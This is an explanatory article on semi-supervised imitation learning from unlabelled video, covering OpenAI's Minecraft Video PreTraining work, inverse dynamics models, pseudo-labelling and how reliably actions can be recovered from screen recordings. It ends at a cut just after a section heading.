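# Learning to act from unlabelled internet video: semi-supervised imitation learning as a source of behavioural priors for agents

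## Agents, actions and the missing labels

Semi-supervised imitation learning trains a computer agent to copy people when most recordings show what they did on screen but not the controls they used. It combines a small set of recordings with logged actions and a much larger set of videos without them. Researchers use the small set to train a model that infers the missing actions in the large one, then train the agent to imitate the large set using the inferred actions. In the best-known example, *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at the AI company OpenAI taught an agent to play the video game Minecraft from videos that players had posted online.

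Learning from unlabelled video is appealing for much more than games. People film themselves editing photographs, building slide decks and booking flights without anyone having to pay them. If an agent could learn from that footage, it would have everyday computer skills before it was given a task.

### What the player sees and does

A person playing Minecraft on an ordinary computer starts with no items in a world made of blocks. The player hits trees to get wood, crafts the wood into tools and digs for better materials, especially diamond. The game advances in ticks, 20 per second.

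At each tick, the picture on the screen is the *observation*, oₜ, and the player's keyboard and mouse input is the *action*, aₜ. Baker and colleagues gave their agent the same picture, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, with no separate map coordinates or inventory list. Each of its actions combined the on/off states of twenty keys and buttons with a mouse movement, rounded to one of eleven steps along each axis. That makes more than 120 million combinations per tick, though many are pointless, such as walking forward and backward at once. Doing nothing also counts as an action, and it is the most common one, which people take in 35% of ticks.

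A *trajectory* is the full record of observations and actions in order: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, and so on to the end of play. *ASH* (Schneider, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that learn long video games, distinguishes this from an observation-only trajectory, o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on, which is all that a video contains. Some papers write s, for *state*, in place of o. The state is everything true of the game at a given moment, including a zombie behind the player, while the observation is only what is on screen.

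A *policy* is a rule or model that gives a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed so far. In symbols, it is π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ). It cannot use future observations, because the agent has not seen them when it acts.

The simplest way to get a policy from a person is *behavioural cloning*: supervised learning in which the policy has to predict the demonstrator's recorded actions. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, describe it as the earliest approach to imitation learning and trace it to Dean Pomerleau, who worked on self-driving vehicles in the 1980s. Training feeds the policy the frames up to some tick, reads off the probability it gave to the action the player really took, and adjusts the model so that this probability rises. Over a whole trajectory the quantity to minimise is

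L(π) = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The loss for each action is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the policy gave it. If the player pressed attack and the policy had given that a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss is large when the policy nearly rules out something that people do, so the policy does best by matching how often they do it. If half the players walk round a lake to the left and half to the right, the loss is lowest when the policy gives each direction a probability of one half. With enough data, the policy learns to act as the players do, including their bad habits. Such a policy is called a *behavioural prior* when it is trained on broad data before any particular task.

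### Why reward alone is not enough

*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrator. The designer writes a reward function, such as one point for the first log of wood, and the agent tries different actions. Training makes the actions that led to reward more probable, to find the policy that collects the most reward on average. This is the standard way to train a capable agent when no large set of labelled demonstrations exists. It is weakest at the start of training, because an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from.

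Minecraft shows how bad this can get. Breaking a log out of a tree takes 60 consecutive attack actions, which for a person means holding down the mouse button for three seconds. Suppose an untrained policy attacks with probability one half at each tick, independently of the tick before. Its chance of getting through all 60 is

(1/2)^60 = 1 / 1,152,921,504,606,846,976 ≈ 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹

or a little under one in a quintillion. Pressing away without a break at twenty ticks a second, it would wait about 3.7 billion years on average for its first unbroken run of 60. Even this is generous, since it assumes that the agent is already facing a tree and never looks away.

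The figure depends heavily on the policy's starting point. If the policy attacks with probability 0.9 when facing a tree, the chance of 60 attacks in a row is about 1 in 560 and the average wait drops below five minutes, which reinforcement learning could work with. But a policy that starts at 0.5 gets no reward to move it towards 0.9 until it collects its first log. A policy trained to imitate people has a good chance of starting near 0.9, because people facing trees hold the attack button down.

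Real training runs are less crude than this calculation, but they have the same problem. Baker and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from a randomly initialised policy, with rewards for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves but never learned to collect logs reliably.

Reinforcement learning can find diamonds in Minecraft without human data, at least in an easier version of the game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called DreamerV3 that did this. The experiment used an earlier group's modified setting for breaking blocks, because a policy that acts at random has trouble keeping a key pressed. Crafting took a single abstract command, whereas a human player drags items around a menu. Even with these changes, the agent obtained a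 diamond in 0.4% of episodes after 100 million steps. So the obstacle is the combination of random exploration with the controls that people use. Researchers can rewrite the controls of a game, but it is much harder to do that for all the software on an office computer.

In other areas of machine learning, when a task is hard to learn from scratch, the usual solution is to start from a pretrained model. *Pretraining* is a long first round of training on broad data, without a specific task in mind, and *fine-tuning* is further training of that model on narrower data or on a reward. Language models owe much of their ability to this sequence. The obvious plan for agents would be to pretrain by behavioural cloning on internet video of people doing things, but behavioural cloning needs the action labels aₜ, which this video lacks.

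### Who kept the keystrokes

A few domains do have recorded actions, and Baker and colleagues name chess, Go and StarCraft. In all three, the platform has to process the moves to run the game, so it can easily store them. The written record of a chess game is a list of actions, and a StarCraft replay is a file of the players' commands from which the program reconstructs the match. Researchers have trained imitation learners on large archives of such records.

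A gameplay video records the picture the game draws but not the keystrokes that produced it. OpenAI noted when announcing the Minecraft work that a viewer can watch someone build an intricate house and still not know the exact sequence of keys and mouse movements. Text has no such gap, because the next word is itself the action. The situation has not changed much since the Minecraft work. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026), a study of the racing game Trackmania, starts from the same problem that gameplay video is abundant but rarely includes the player's inputs.

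Paying people to record themselves works, but it is too expensive at the scale of internet video. Baker and colleagues paid contractors $20 an hour to play while a keystroke logger ran. At that rate, the roughly 70,000 hours of video they used would have cost about $1.4 million in wages alone.

### From the agent's own experience to a human seed

An agent's own actions can always be recorded. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) builds a method on this, with YouTube tutorials among its motivating examples. The agent first acts at random while software logs each state, the action taken and the next state. The researchers use this log to train an *inverse dynamics model* (IDM), which infers an action from the states before and after it. They then run the IDM on demonstrations that contain only states, and use its most probable action at each step as a *pseudo-label*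 in place of the missing recorded action. Finally, they train a policy on the pseudo-labels by ordinary behavioural cloning. If further practice is feasible, the cloned policy acts in the environment, the researchers use the new experience to improve the IDM, and the cycle repeats.

Torabi and colleagues tested their method on four simulated control problems. The amount of random practice ranged from 1,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart to 500,000 for making a four-legged "ant" run. Unlike the methods it was compared with, theirs had no access to the demonstrator's actions. It still matched the demonstrator at balancing the pole and came close to the best of the other methods on the ant, though it fell behind them at driving a car up a hill. Two of the other methods learn by interacting with the environment after they receive the demonstrations, and they needed at least 40 times as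 many interactions to reach the same performance. The conditions were favourable, however, because the demonstrators were trained programs and the states were short lists of ready-made numbers, such as positions and angles, rather than pixels.

In a larger world, this method can become circular. The IDM can label tree-chopping only if its training data contain something like it, but those data come from the agent, which will not chop trees until it has learned from correctly labelled examples. Baker and colleagues raised this objection to Torabi and colleagues' approach and avoided the problem by hiring contractors. Contractors playing normally reach most of the situations that matter, so the IDM can learn once from their logged play and then stay fixed. This small set of recordings with known actions is the *labelled seed*. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised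 Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, separating problems with a small labelled dataset and a very large unlabelled one, both fixed in advance, from work in which the agent builds up the labelled data by interacting.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection and shows a way to address it without contractors. It pairs an IDM with a *video planner*, a model that predicts the next frames of a competent performance so that the IDM can turn the predicted change into an action. The experiment used Minecraft with its controls unsimplified. Random walks teach an IDM little besides walking, and with an IDM trained on them, the agent climbed a hill in a woodland world every time but never chopped a tree. The agent then practised following the planner's predicted frames, learning from whatever its attempts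 produced, and its success rate at chopping a tree rose to 100%.

Schneider and colleagues also revived the self-taught approach. Their agent plays until it gets stuck, retrains its IDM on its own play and some random play, then uses the IDM to label internet videos that resemble the place where it is stuck. In eight hours of Pokémon Emerald, it passed an average of 11.2 of 12 milestones, compared with 9.3 for the best alternative they tested.

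These newer systems can therefore do without a human seed, but they need somewhere to practise. A game can be restarted a thousand times without harm, but *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) points out that running a half-trained policy on a physical robot is often infeasible, because someone has to keep it safe, reset the scene and supply rewards in real time. Torabi and colleagues raised the same concern about cars learning on city streets. The version with a fixed seed requires no practice while the policy is learning to imitate, so it has the best chance of working outside games.

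### The case in six premises

Baker and colleagues tested their method only in Minecraft but presented it as general. Their argument has six premises, each of which needs its own evidence. The method can produce a useful policy only if the first four are all true.

1. The web holds enough recordings of skilled behaviour to learn from.
2. A model can recover the actions from the frames.
3. Learning to recover actions takes far fewer labelled examples than learning to imitate.
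4. Cloning the recovered actions, mistakes included, yields a policy that does useful things.
5. Starting from that policy makes later training on a particular task cheaper, or makes it possible where it was not before.
6. The recipe carries over to other domains.

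## How pretraining on video differs from pretraining on text and images

Many agents already start from a language or image model pretrained on web data, so the case for cloning behaviour from web video depends on what a behavioural prior provides that those models lack.

### An average over many people

Behavioural cloning trains a model to match how often people take each action. The resulting behavioural prior, π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), is therefore an average of the policies of everyone in the training data, weighted by how likely each person is to have produced the recording so far.

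Suppose the agent is facing a tree. Of the players in the training videos whose last few seconds looked like this, 80% were collecting wood and attacked with probability 0.9. The other 20% were passing by and attacked with probability 0.1. The prior then attacks with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the last few seconds also show a zombie chasing the player, perhaps only 10% of players in that position were trying to collect wood. The probability then drops to 0.18, though nobody has given the agent a goal in either case.

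Other models can learn from the same videos without being behavioural priors. The table shows what each would produce for the agent at the tree.

| Model | Output | What it needs before it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural prior | A probability for each action | Nothing more |
| Representation prior | Features that encode the tree, the light and the held item | A policy trained on top of the features |
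| Video prediction model | Likely next frames, such as cracks spreading in the trunk | An IDM to turn the change into an action |
| Value function | The chance of reaching some goal, such as holding a log | A way to tell which action raises that chance |
| Goal-conditioned policy | A probability for each action, given a goal | A goal |

The video prediction model comes closest to a behavioural prior, because what people do affects which frame comes next. The law of total probability connects the two:

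p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ) = Σₐ π(a | o₁, …, oₜ) · p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a)

The left side is the video model's prediction. The right side sums, over all actions, the behavioural prior's probability for each action times the chance that the action leads to the frame. A good video model must capture people's habits in some form, but it outputs only this sum. If two actions always lead to the same frames, video alone cannot show which one people prefer. Some newer systems combine the two approaches. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) describes models that predict an action together with its visual consequences.

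A value function can also be learned from video without action labels. During pretraining, Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) uses a later frame of a video as the goal for the earlier part, and the value is roughly the probability of reaching that frame. It then uses a smaller dataset with recorded actions to turn the pretrained model into an agent.

Baker and colleagues later tried to add goals to their Minecraft policy by training it on video with captions of what the players were saying. When they gave it the sentence "I'm going to explore", the agent travelled further from its starting point. But when they asked for a wooden pickaxe and it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, as most players with those materials would.

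### Where the labels come from

In text, the next word is itself the action, so every document is a demonstration of writing with exact action labels. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) similarly likens supervised fine-tuning of language models to behavioural cloning.

In video, an inverse dynamics model (IDM) has to infer the actions, so the policy learns from the IDM's mistakes as well as the players'. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* reports that FDM-1, a model trained on screen recordings, controlled the mouse better when trained on inferred actions than on a smaller set of recorded ones. Its typing improved more slowly, which the company attributes to noise from the IDM.

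Captioned images contain no actions to infer. Pretraining on them can produce features that distinguish a tree from a house, but using those features to act still requires training a policy. *Cortex* (2026) trains one for the shooting game Quake by cloning human play while keeping the visual features fixed.

Text's advantage is mostly limited to writing tasks. As Pantograph points out, most text is not a transcript of an agent interacting with an environment. A recipe, for example, records the cook's words but not their hand movements. Data has this advantage when it contains what the model has to output, as some videos do.

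Unlabelled video doesn't record which actions were taken, so it resembles a text corpus with every verb deleted. A language model trained on that corpus would learn to write without verbs. To get normal prose, researchers could use the same method as for video: train a second model on a few complete documents to fill each gap from the words on both sides, run it over the corpus, and train the language model on the result. In "She ___ the letter, ___ it into an envelope and ___ a stamp on the front", the likely answers are "folded", "slid" and "stuck". If the author actually wrote "signed" in the first gap, the second model couldn't tell from the rest of the sentence. The language model would therefore learn from a corpus in which "folded" appears slightly too often.

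If a film of a pianist leaves the hands out of shot, the keys pressed can be identified only from the sound. Good sound is enough, because each key has its own pitch. The resulting notes can train a policy for a digital piano, where the actions are notes. They are not enough to train a robot with fingers, since a pianist can play the same notes with many different fingerings.

Standard Intelligence faced this problem when labelling screen recordings. If a "K" appears in a document, the user almost certainly pressed the K key. Copying text, however, usually changes nothing on the screen, and the evidence appears only when the user pastes the text, perhaps minutes later. The company's IDM therefore uses minutes of the recording to label such actions. If the user never pastes the text, the recording may contain no trace of the copy command, and then no IDM can recover it.

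### Acting changes what comes next

A policy's actions affect what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's answers have no effect on the next image it receives. If an agent turns left, the next frame shows whatever is on the left. The same is true of a language model generating long text, because each word it produces becomes part of its input. In both cases, a small departure from human behaviour can lead to inputs that make the next departure more likely.

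Early in their project, Baker and colleagues found that the cloned policy often did nothing in more than 95% of ticks, compared with 35% for people. This may be because standing still produces a run of identical frames, and people in the videos who had been standing still mostly continued to do so. An early design that chose each key independently also produced far more idle ticks. After they removed idle frames from the training data, the agent crafted more of every item they measured.

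### Six seconds of history

Video uses far more data than text to record the same amount of behaviour. Standard Intelligence estimates that *vision-language models*, which take pictures and text as input, need a million tokens for one minute of screen recording at 30 frames per second. (Tokens are the small units into which a model divides its input.) Someone typing 40 words in that minute produces about 50 tokens of text, so the video uses roughly 20,000 times as many tokens. The company's own video encoder fits nearly two hours into a million tokens, but older systems could use very little history.

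The Minecraft policy had a window of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Chopping a single log takes three seconds, and a proficient player needs about 50 seconds to make a crafting table. The policy can still complete a longer sequence if the screen shows its progress, for example through the items in the bar at the bottom.

Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, examined tasks where the screen gives the agent less information about what to do. The tasks came from a 2022 competition whose organisers supplied the Minecraft policy, fine-tuned on each task, as a baseline. In one task, the agent had to carry a bucket of water up a mountain, empty it to make a waterfall, then climb down and turn round to look at the waterfall. Close up, a mountainside looks much the same whether the agent is climbing up or down, and the bucket is a small detail in the picture. The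 baseline agent emptied the bucket in random places and wandered on. In a house-building task, it ran about and occasionally dropped its materials.

Ishida solved the waterfall task with a hand-written rule. Once the agent had used the bucket, a program turned the agent round, moved it backwards for five seconds and ended the attempt. In effect, this gave the agent one bit of memory that lasted longer than six seconds. With a similar rule for two of the other tasks and a better training setup, the entry came third out of 63 teams.

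### Does learning to act produce better features?

Baker and colleagues also suggested, but did not test, that their method could produce better general-purpose features, even for tasks that involve no acting, such as explaining what is happening in a video. The important things in a scene tend to affect what people do in it. For example, a model has to detect a zombie to predict that a player is about to run away from it.

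These features might leave out details that rarely affect a player's next action, such as the colour of the sky. According to *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), earlier work used inverse dynamics in order to ignore whatever is irrelevant to action. This is useful for an agent but could be a handicap for a model that has to describe those details.

There is now good evidence that action data improve visual features for robots. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) started from SigLIP 2, a model trained to match images with text, and trained it further to match images with the hand movements that came next. They used about 32,000 hours of first-person video, with hand positions estimated by software in most of the video. They then froze the features and trained a robot policy on them, with 150 to 200 demonstrations per task. The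 average success rate over six tasks, including folding shorts and pouring, was 76%, compared with 43% for the best of eight alternatives, SigLIP 2 itself. Each task had only 12 trials, but the gap is large.

This supports only part of the original claim. The gain came on top of image-text pretraining, and the robot tests measured acting rather than describing. Sharma and colleagues also tried pretraining the features to predict the hand movements directly, which is closer to behavioural cloning, and got nothing useful. Direct prediction gives one movement instead of a probability for each possible movement, so the failure is inconclusive evidence against the claim.

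Evidence about more general abilities is mostly unfavourable. Robotics researchers often fine-tune a vision-language model to output robot actions, and the model tends to get worse at everything else. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that one model's score on POPE, a test of whether named objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so a score that low probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers. The score is therefore weak evidence about what the model's features still contained.

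*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that after fine-tuning on robot actions, a model did much worse with symbols such as arrows and traffic signs but just as well as before with colours. The paper suggests this is because robot data involve colours but rarely involve such symbols. If that is right, action training preserves the abilities that the recorded behaviour depends on, and the original claim would be more likely to hold for footage of people who read signs and act on them.

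Forgetting is also avoidable. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, attribute it to the mismatch between web data and robot data. They prevented it by describing the robot's actions in ordinary language and making only small changes to the model. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) repairs the damage after fine-tuning by merging the fine-tuned model's parameters with the original's.

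Outside robotics, *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of 32 people playing simple video games. Models fine-tuned to operate computers predicted the brain activity about as well overall as vision-language models did, although action training had reorganised their features. More encouragingly, *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that training a multimodal language model to play games improved its performance on maths problems and general questions with pictures. But that training used reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that imitation would have the same effect.

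### How much text and images already supply

A more serious challenge to video pretraining is that text and images may already provide much of what an agent needs. A language model can learn from a written Minecraft guide that planks come from logs, without any gameplay footage. According to Standard Intelligence, developers have usually built computer-use agents by fine-tuning a vision-language model on annotated screenshots and then applying reinforcement learning.

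*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) measured how much pretraining on images and text helps simulated robots. Lin, Huang and colleagues trained the same policy twice, once starting from a vision-language model and once from scratch. The pretrained version succeeded 92.4% of the time on long tabletop tasks, compared with 66.6% from scratch. On household tasks for a humanoid robot, it succeeded 49.5% of the time, compared with 20.3% from scratch. *GroundingPI* (2026) also reports that more pretraining on locating objects in images improves later action learning.

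The pretrained model gave these robots a better understanding of scenes and instructions but no habits of movement, which they still had to learn from labelled demonstrations. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that video captures information about the physical world that is hard to express in language. A small example is the exact path of a mouse dragging an item across a menu.

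Pretraining on text and images and pretraining on behaviour may therefore be complementary. In a driving test by Standard Intelligence, behavioural pretraining improved on visual features alone. FDM-1 and a second model used the same video encoder, but only FDM-1 had also learned to predict people's actions from internet video. Both then trained on less than an hour of driving data. FDM-1 began with 50% accuracy at choosing between left, right and no key press, well above the second model, and its accuracy rose faster with more data. *NitroGen* (2026), which learns to imitate gameplay from more than 1,000 games, reports up to 52% higher success on unseen games than training from scratch, but that comparison does not show how much of the gain came from learned behaviour and how much from better vision.

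FDM-1 used nothing from a language model, so its result does not show how much behavioural pretraining would add to a strong vision-language model. The nearest evidence is from Lin and colleagues, who found that further pretraining on recorded robot actions made their vision-language models better starting points for policies, and that it worked best when it changed the original features only slightly.

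## Inferring an action from what happened next

Cloning behaviour from web video depends on the second premise, that a model can recover people's actions from the frames. For a recording of n frames, the inverse dynamics model (IDM) gives a probability to each action that the person might have taken at time t:

p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₙ)

A policy, π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), predicts an action using only the frames up to the present, while the inverse dynamics model (IDM) also uses the frames that came afterwards. This makes the IDM's task much easier. When a player is standing by a tree, a policy has to predict whether the player is about to chop it. If cracks spread through the trunk in the next few frames, the IDM can infer that the player was attacking without having to infer why.

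### Inside the Minecraft model

Baker and colleagues built an inverse dynamics model (IDM) with about half a billion weights. It takes in 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play, and labels them all at once.

The frames first pass through a temporal convolution, a layer that combines each pixel with the same pixel in the two frames before and the two frames after. The researchers found this layer, which picks up motion immediately, extremely important. An image network then processes each frame separately and condenses it into a list of 4,096 numbers. Finally, the lists go through four blocks of *attention*, a mechanism that lets the model use other frames to interpret each frame. The IDM's attention is unmasked, so it can use frames from several seconds later as well as earlier ones, whereas a policy's attention is masked to exclude later frames.

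The model uses the result to produce a separate on/off probability for each key and a probability for each of the eleven steps of mouse movement on each axis. Training uses the same loss as behavioural cloning, summed over the keys and both mouse axes.

Near the end of a clip, the model has few future frames to use, and at the last frame it has no more information than a policy. Baker and colleagues therefore moved the 128-frame window along each video 64 frames at a time and kept only the middle 64 labels from each window. Except at the very start and end of a video, every label then has at least 1.6 seconds of footage on either side.

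### What the accuracy figures mean

The best version was trained on 1,962 hours of contractors' play. On contractor recordings outside the training set, it predicted keypresses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement (R² = 0.97).

The keypress figure of 90.6% is harder to interpret, because the appendix on the model's training doesn't define it. It could be the share of correct predictions over all twenty keys at every tick. If players hold two keys at a time on average, a model that always predicted "off" would score 90%, so 90.6% would be a poor result. If errors on different keys were independent, all twenty keys would be right in only 0.906²⁰, or 14%, of ticks. The figure could instead be the share of ticks in which every key is right. That would be a very good result, and if errors were again independent, each key would be right about 99.5% of the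 time. The first reading is unlikely, because the policy trained on these labels learned to chop trees and craft tables.

The test recordings also came from the same source as the training data. Contractors used a custom recorder with a fixed window size, brightness and field of view, and they couldn't change the graphics settings. People who post videos choose their own settings. To make the IDM less sensitive to these differences, Baker and colleagues randomly varied the colours and contrast of the training clips and slightly rotated and stretched them. But they had no keystrokes from the web players, so they couldn't measure the IDM's accuracy on the videos it was meant to label.

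The policy's training gives indirect evidence that the web videos and the contractor recordings differ. As the policy trained on web video, it kept getting better at predicting the labels on web videos it had not trained on, but after seven passes through the data it started getting worse at predicting the contractors' actions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have played differently or their recordings may have looked different.

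People can also check labels on web video by eye. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, trained an IDM for software tutorials on YouTube and evaluated it by blinded manual review of tutorials outside its training data. Reviewers can tell whether a predicted click landed on the right button, but they see the same frames as the model, so they can't detect a keypress that left no trace in them.

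### Which actions leave a trace

A screenshot shows only part of a computer's state. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can name the action that happened between two screenshots. It distinguishes what is visible from hidden state, such as the clipboard, files on disk and the state of running programs. An IDM can recover an action only if the action eventually changes what is visible on screen.

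Many actions change the screen immediately. A typed letter appears, a click opens a menu, and a turn of the camera moves the whole picture.

Some actions become visible only later, such as a copy command, which shows up when the user pastes. Whether an inverse dynamics model (IDM) can label these actions depends on how much of the recording it sees. *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, from the research group p(doom), describes an IDM trained on Mac screen recordings that works from ten screenshots covering two seconds. If the user pastes a minute after copying, the screenshots from around the copy contain no evidence of it.

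*Watch and Learn* (2026) leaves keyboard shortcuts out of its IDM because its data from web pages rarely capture them. It points out that most shortcuts have an equivalent in a menu or toolbar, so an agent can still do almost everything without them. That is reasonable for the agent, but when the person in a video uses a shortcut, the labels omit that action. For example, text copied and pasted with shortcuts appears in a document with no copy action in the labels.

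Some actions have little or no visible effect. Saving a file may change a single character in the title bar, or nothing. In the Trackmania study, Pillai and colleagues describe a driver who brakes while the car is in the air. They note that an invisible keypress is irrelevant only if it has no later consequences. A keypress that uses up a limited resource, for example, can matter long after the clip has ended.

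*Desktop-Delta Bench* gives a rough idea of how common such problems are. It uses recordings of people doing office work on Linux, with one frame from before each action and one from after it. A reviewer kept only the pairs in which the two frames pointed to a single action, which left 1,550 of 2,732. The other 43% show that two frames are often too few even for a person to identify the action. A longer stretch of video would probably have resolved some of the rejected pairs, for instance where a program was slow to respond, so 43% is not the share of actions that no IDM could label.

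### When two actions have the same effect

In a web browser, the space bar and the Page Down key both move a page down by about one screen. Suppose that when people in the labelled seed do this, 70% press Page Down and 30% press the space bar. An ideal IDM sees the page move and applies Bayes' rule:

p(Page Down | frames) = (0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7

Each 1 is the probability that the key moves the page this way. The frames rule out the other keys but do not change the ratio between these two. A larger model or more labelled data would not help, since 0.7 is already correct.

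When the IDM gives one key a probability of 70% and the space bar 30%, always choosing the most probable action, as Torabi and colleagues did, gives the right label 70% of the time but removes the space bar from the dataset. Drawing the label at random from the IDM's probabilities is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but both keys then appear as often as they should. Baker and colleagues define their training objective with labels drawn this way. Random sampling suits behavioural cloning, which learns how often people take each action.

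The 0.7 comes from the seed, however, not the video. If 80% of the people in the web videos use the space bar, the IDM will still favour Page Down, and the cloned policy will learn the contractors' habit. This hardly matters for scrolling, because either key scrolls the page, but it does matter when the two actions have different consequences that the recording doesn't show.

Predicting each key separately can add errors when the frames are ambiguous. Suppose the player either moved forward and attacked or moved left and dropped an item, and the frames fit both equally well. Sampling each key separately will sometimes produce "forward and drop", which matches neither possibility. Typing is especially prone to this mistake, and Standard Intelligence found typos extremely common in its labels until it switched to a model that fills in its most confident predictions first and uses them to infer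 the rest.

Researchers can avoid some of the ambiguity by labelling the effect of an action instead of the physical gesture. The *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that prompts a model to list the user's actions from the frames of a tutorial. The system uses one label for all vertical scrolling, whether by wheel or trackpad, and bases the amount on how far the content moved, so half a screen counts as 5.

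### Where the errors are

A good average can hide failures on rare keys. In Trackmania, players press W to accelerate about four times as often as they press A or D to steer, so a model that always answers "W" looks better than it is. Pillai and colleagues therefore scored each key with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a real keypress that the model correctly identified. Ticks where the model correctly predicted that the key was up don't count, so a model can't score well on a rare key by always predicting that it is up.

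Their models used only five frames, a quarter of a second, to infer the keys held in the middle frame. They trained on about 25 minutes of Trackmania and took the test on 23 minutes from other recordings. The researchers then trained the best design on an hour of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a first-person action game, and tested it on 20 minutes. It produced these scores:

| Key | Trackmania | Cyberpunk 2077 |
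|---|---|---|
| W (forward) | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| A (left) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| D (right) | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| S (brake or back) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Space | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Average F1 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Plain accuracy | 93.8% | 91.1% |

The model's F1 scores for detecting left and right were much lower on the second game than on the first, although its plain accuracy was almost as high.

Many of the mistakes involved the camera, which moves independently of the player. When a car was stuck against a barrier, the camera's motion made reversing to the right look like driving forward to the left. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, the model labelled walking backward down a bare corridor as walking forward.

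Architecture made the largest difference. A small convolutional network averaged 0.37 on Trackmania, while a much larger model that combined convolution with attention reached 0.75. Adding *optical flow*, an estimate of how far each pixel moved between frames, raised the average to 0.79. Nearly all of that gain came from the space bar, which players press only once per attempt to reset the car. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance. Pillai and colleagues recommend longer clips for actions with delayed effects, although lengthening theirs from 0.25 to 0.8 seconds brought no improvement. Many delayed effects probably take longer than that to appear.

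Their most worrying result is that the best IDM scored only slightly higher than a typical policy, which sees no future frames. The IDM scored 0.92 on W and 0.87 on the steering keys, while a policy that has learned to play Trackmania typically scores about 0.9 and 0.8. Pillai and colleagues suspect that the IDM was partly learning what drivers usually do, which is also what an ideal IDM relies on when the frames are ambiguous. An advantage may be unusually hard to show in Trackmania, though, because the road largely dictates the steering. The IDM also had only 25 minutes of training data.

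In screen recordings, the errors are concentrated in keyboard commands. Pillai and colleagues report that the IDM in *VideoAgentTrek* had an overall F1 of 0.78, but only 0.14 for key presses, compared with 0.86 for scrolling. *Desktop-Delta Bench* found a similar weakness in general-purpose models not specifically trained as IDMs. The best of the eight, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.96 on clicks and 0.93 on typed text, but 0.75 on drags, 0.70 on scrolls and 0.66 on key commands. It named the exact key combination only 46.4% of the time. The test used only pairs that had passed the reviewer's check, so the model would probably score lower on ordinary recordings.

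A model trained to infer actions from video can do fairly well overall. p(doom) reports an F1 of 0.86 on 44 clips of office-style work on a Mac. For mouse movements, the predicted direction was almost perfect, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction), but R² was only 0.66, so the model is probably better at inferring which way the cursor went than how far. p(doom) also warns that the model can miss or invent actions that leave no visible evidence, and that it can confuse Cmd, the Mac's shortcut key, with Ctrl, the Windows equivalent. If it labels a Windows tutorial with Mac shortcuts, an agent that learns from those labels will press the wrong keys.

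## Why a small labelled seed can be enough

The third premise is that training an inverse dynamics model (IDM) takes far fewer labelled hours than cloning people directly. Otherwise, even an accurate IDM would be of little use. One reason to expect the IDM to need fewer is its access to later frames. Baker and colleagues gave another reason, which is that the mechanics of a game are usually much simpler than the range of things people do in it.

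### How many hours Minecraft needed

Baker and colleagues trained an IDM and a cloned policy on the same labelled contractor recordings and found that the IDM was roughly 100 times more data-efficient.

Part of this gap may exist because the IDM's task is easier. If half the players at a fork go left, no policy can predict the turn correctly more than half the time, however many labels it has, while an IDM can be right every time. So a policy could have learned all it can and still predict worse than an IDM. Checking whether a small seed leads to a capable agent is more informative than comparing prediction accuracy.

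The researchers trained several IDMs on different amounts of contractor play and used each one to label the same set of about 3,000 hours of web video, taken from the first five minutes of videos in which players start a new world. They then trained a new policy from scratch on each set of labels, so only the size of the seed varied.

The agents crafted nothing when the labelled seed was less than 10 hours long, and made crafting tables only when it was at least 50 hours. Crafting rates rose quickly up to 100 hours and then levelled off, and the remaining differences were probably noise. The IDM kept getting more accurate with more data, but this no longer made the agent better at crafting.

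These results come from one training run per seed size and cover only the opening minutes of the game. Later activities, such as smelting iron, appear less often in 100 hours of ordinary play, so the levelling off at 100 hours may not apply to them.

Labelled data was much less effective when the researchers used it to train policies directly by behavioural cloning. Policies trained on up to 1,000 hours of contractor play, with the recorded actions, did not make crafting tables. In the same experiments, policies made them only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of web video. Yet 50 labelled hours had been enough when combined with 3,000 hours of beginners' video. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the beginners' videos concentrate on exactly the behaviour being measured, but the twentyfold difference in labelled hours is large enough to allow for that.

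### What the seed cost

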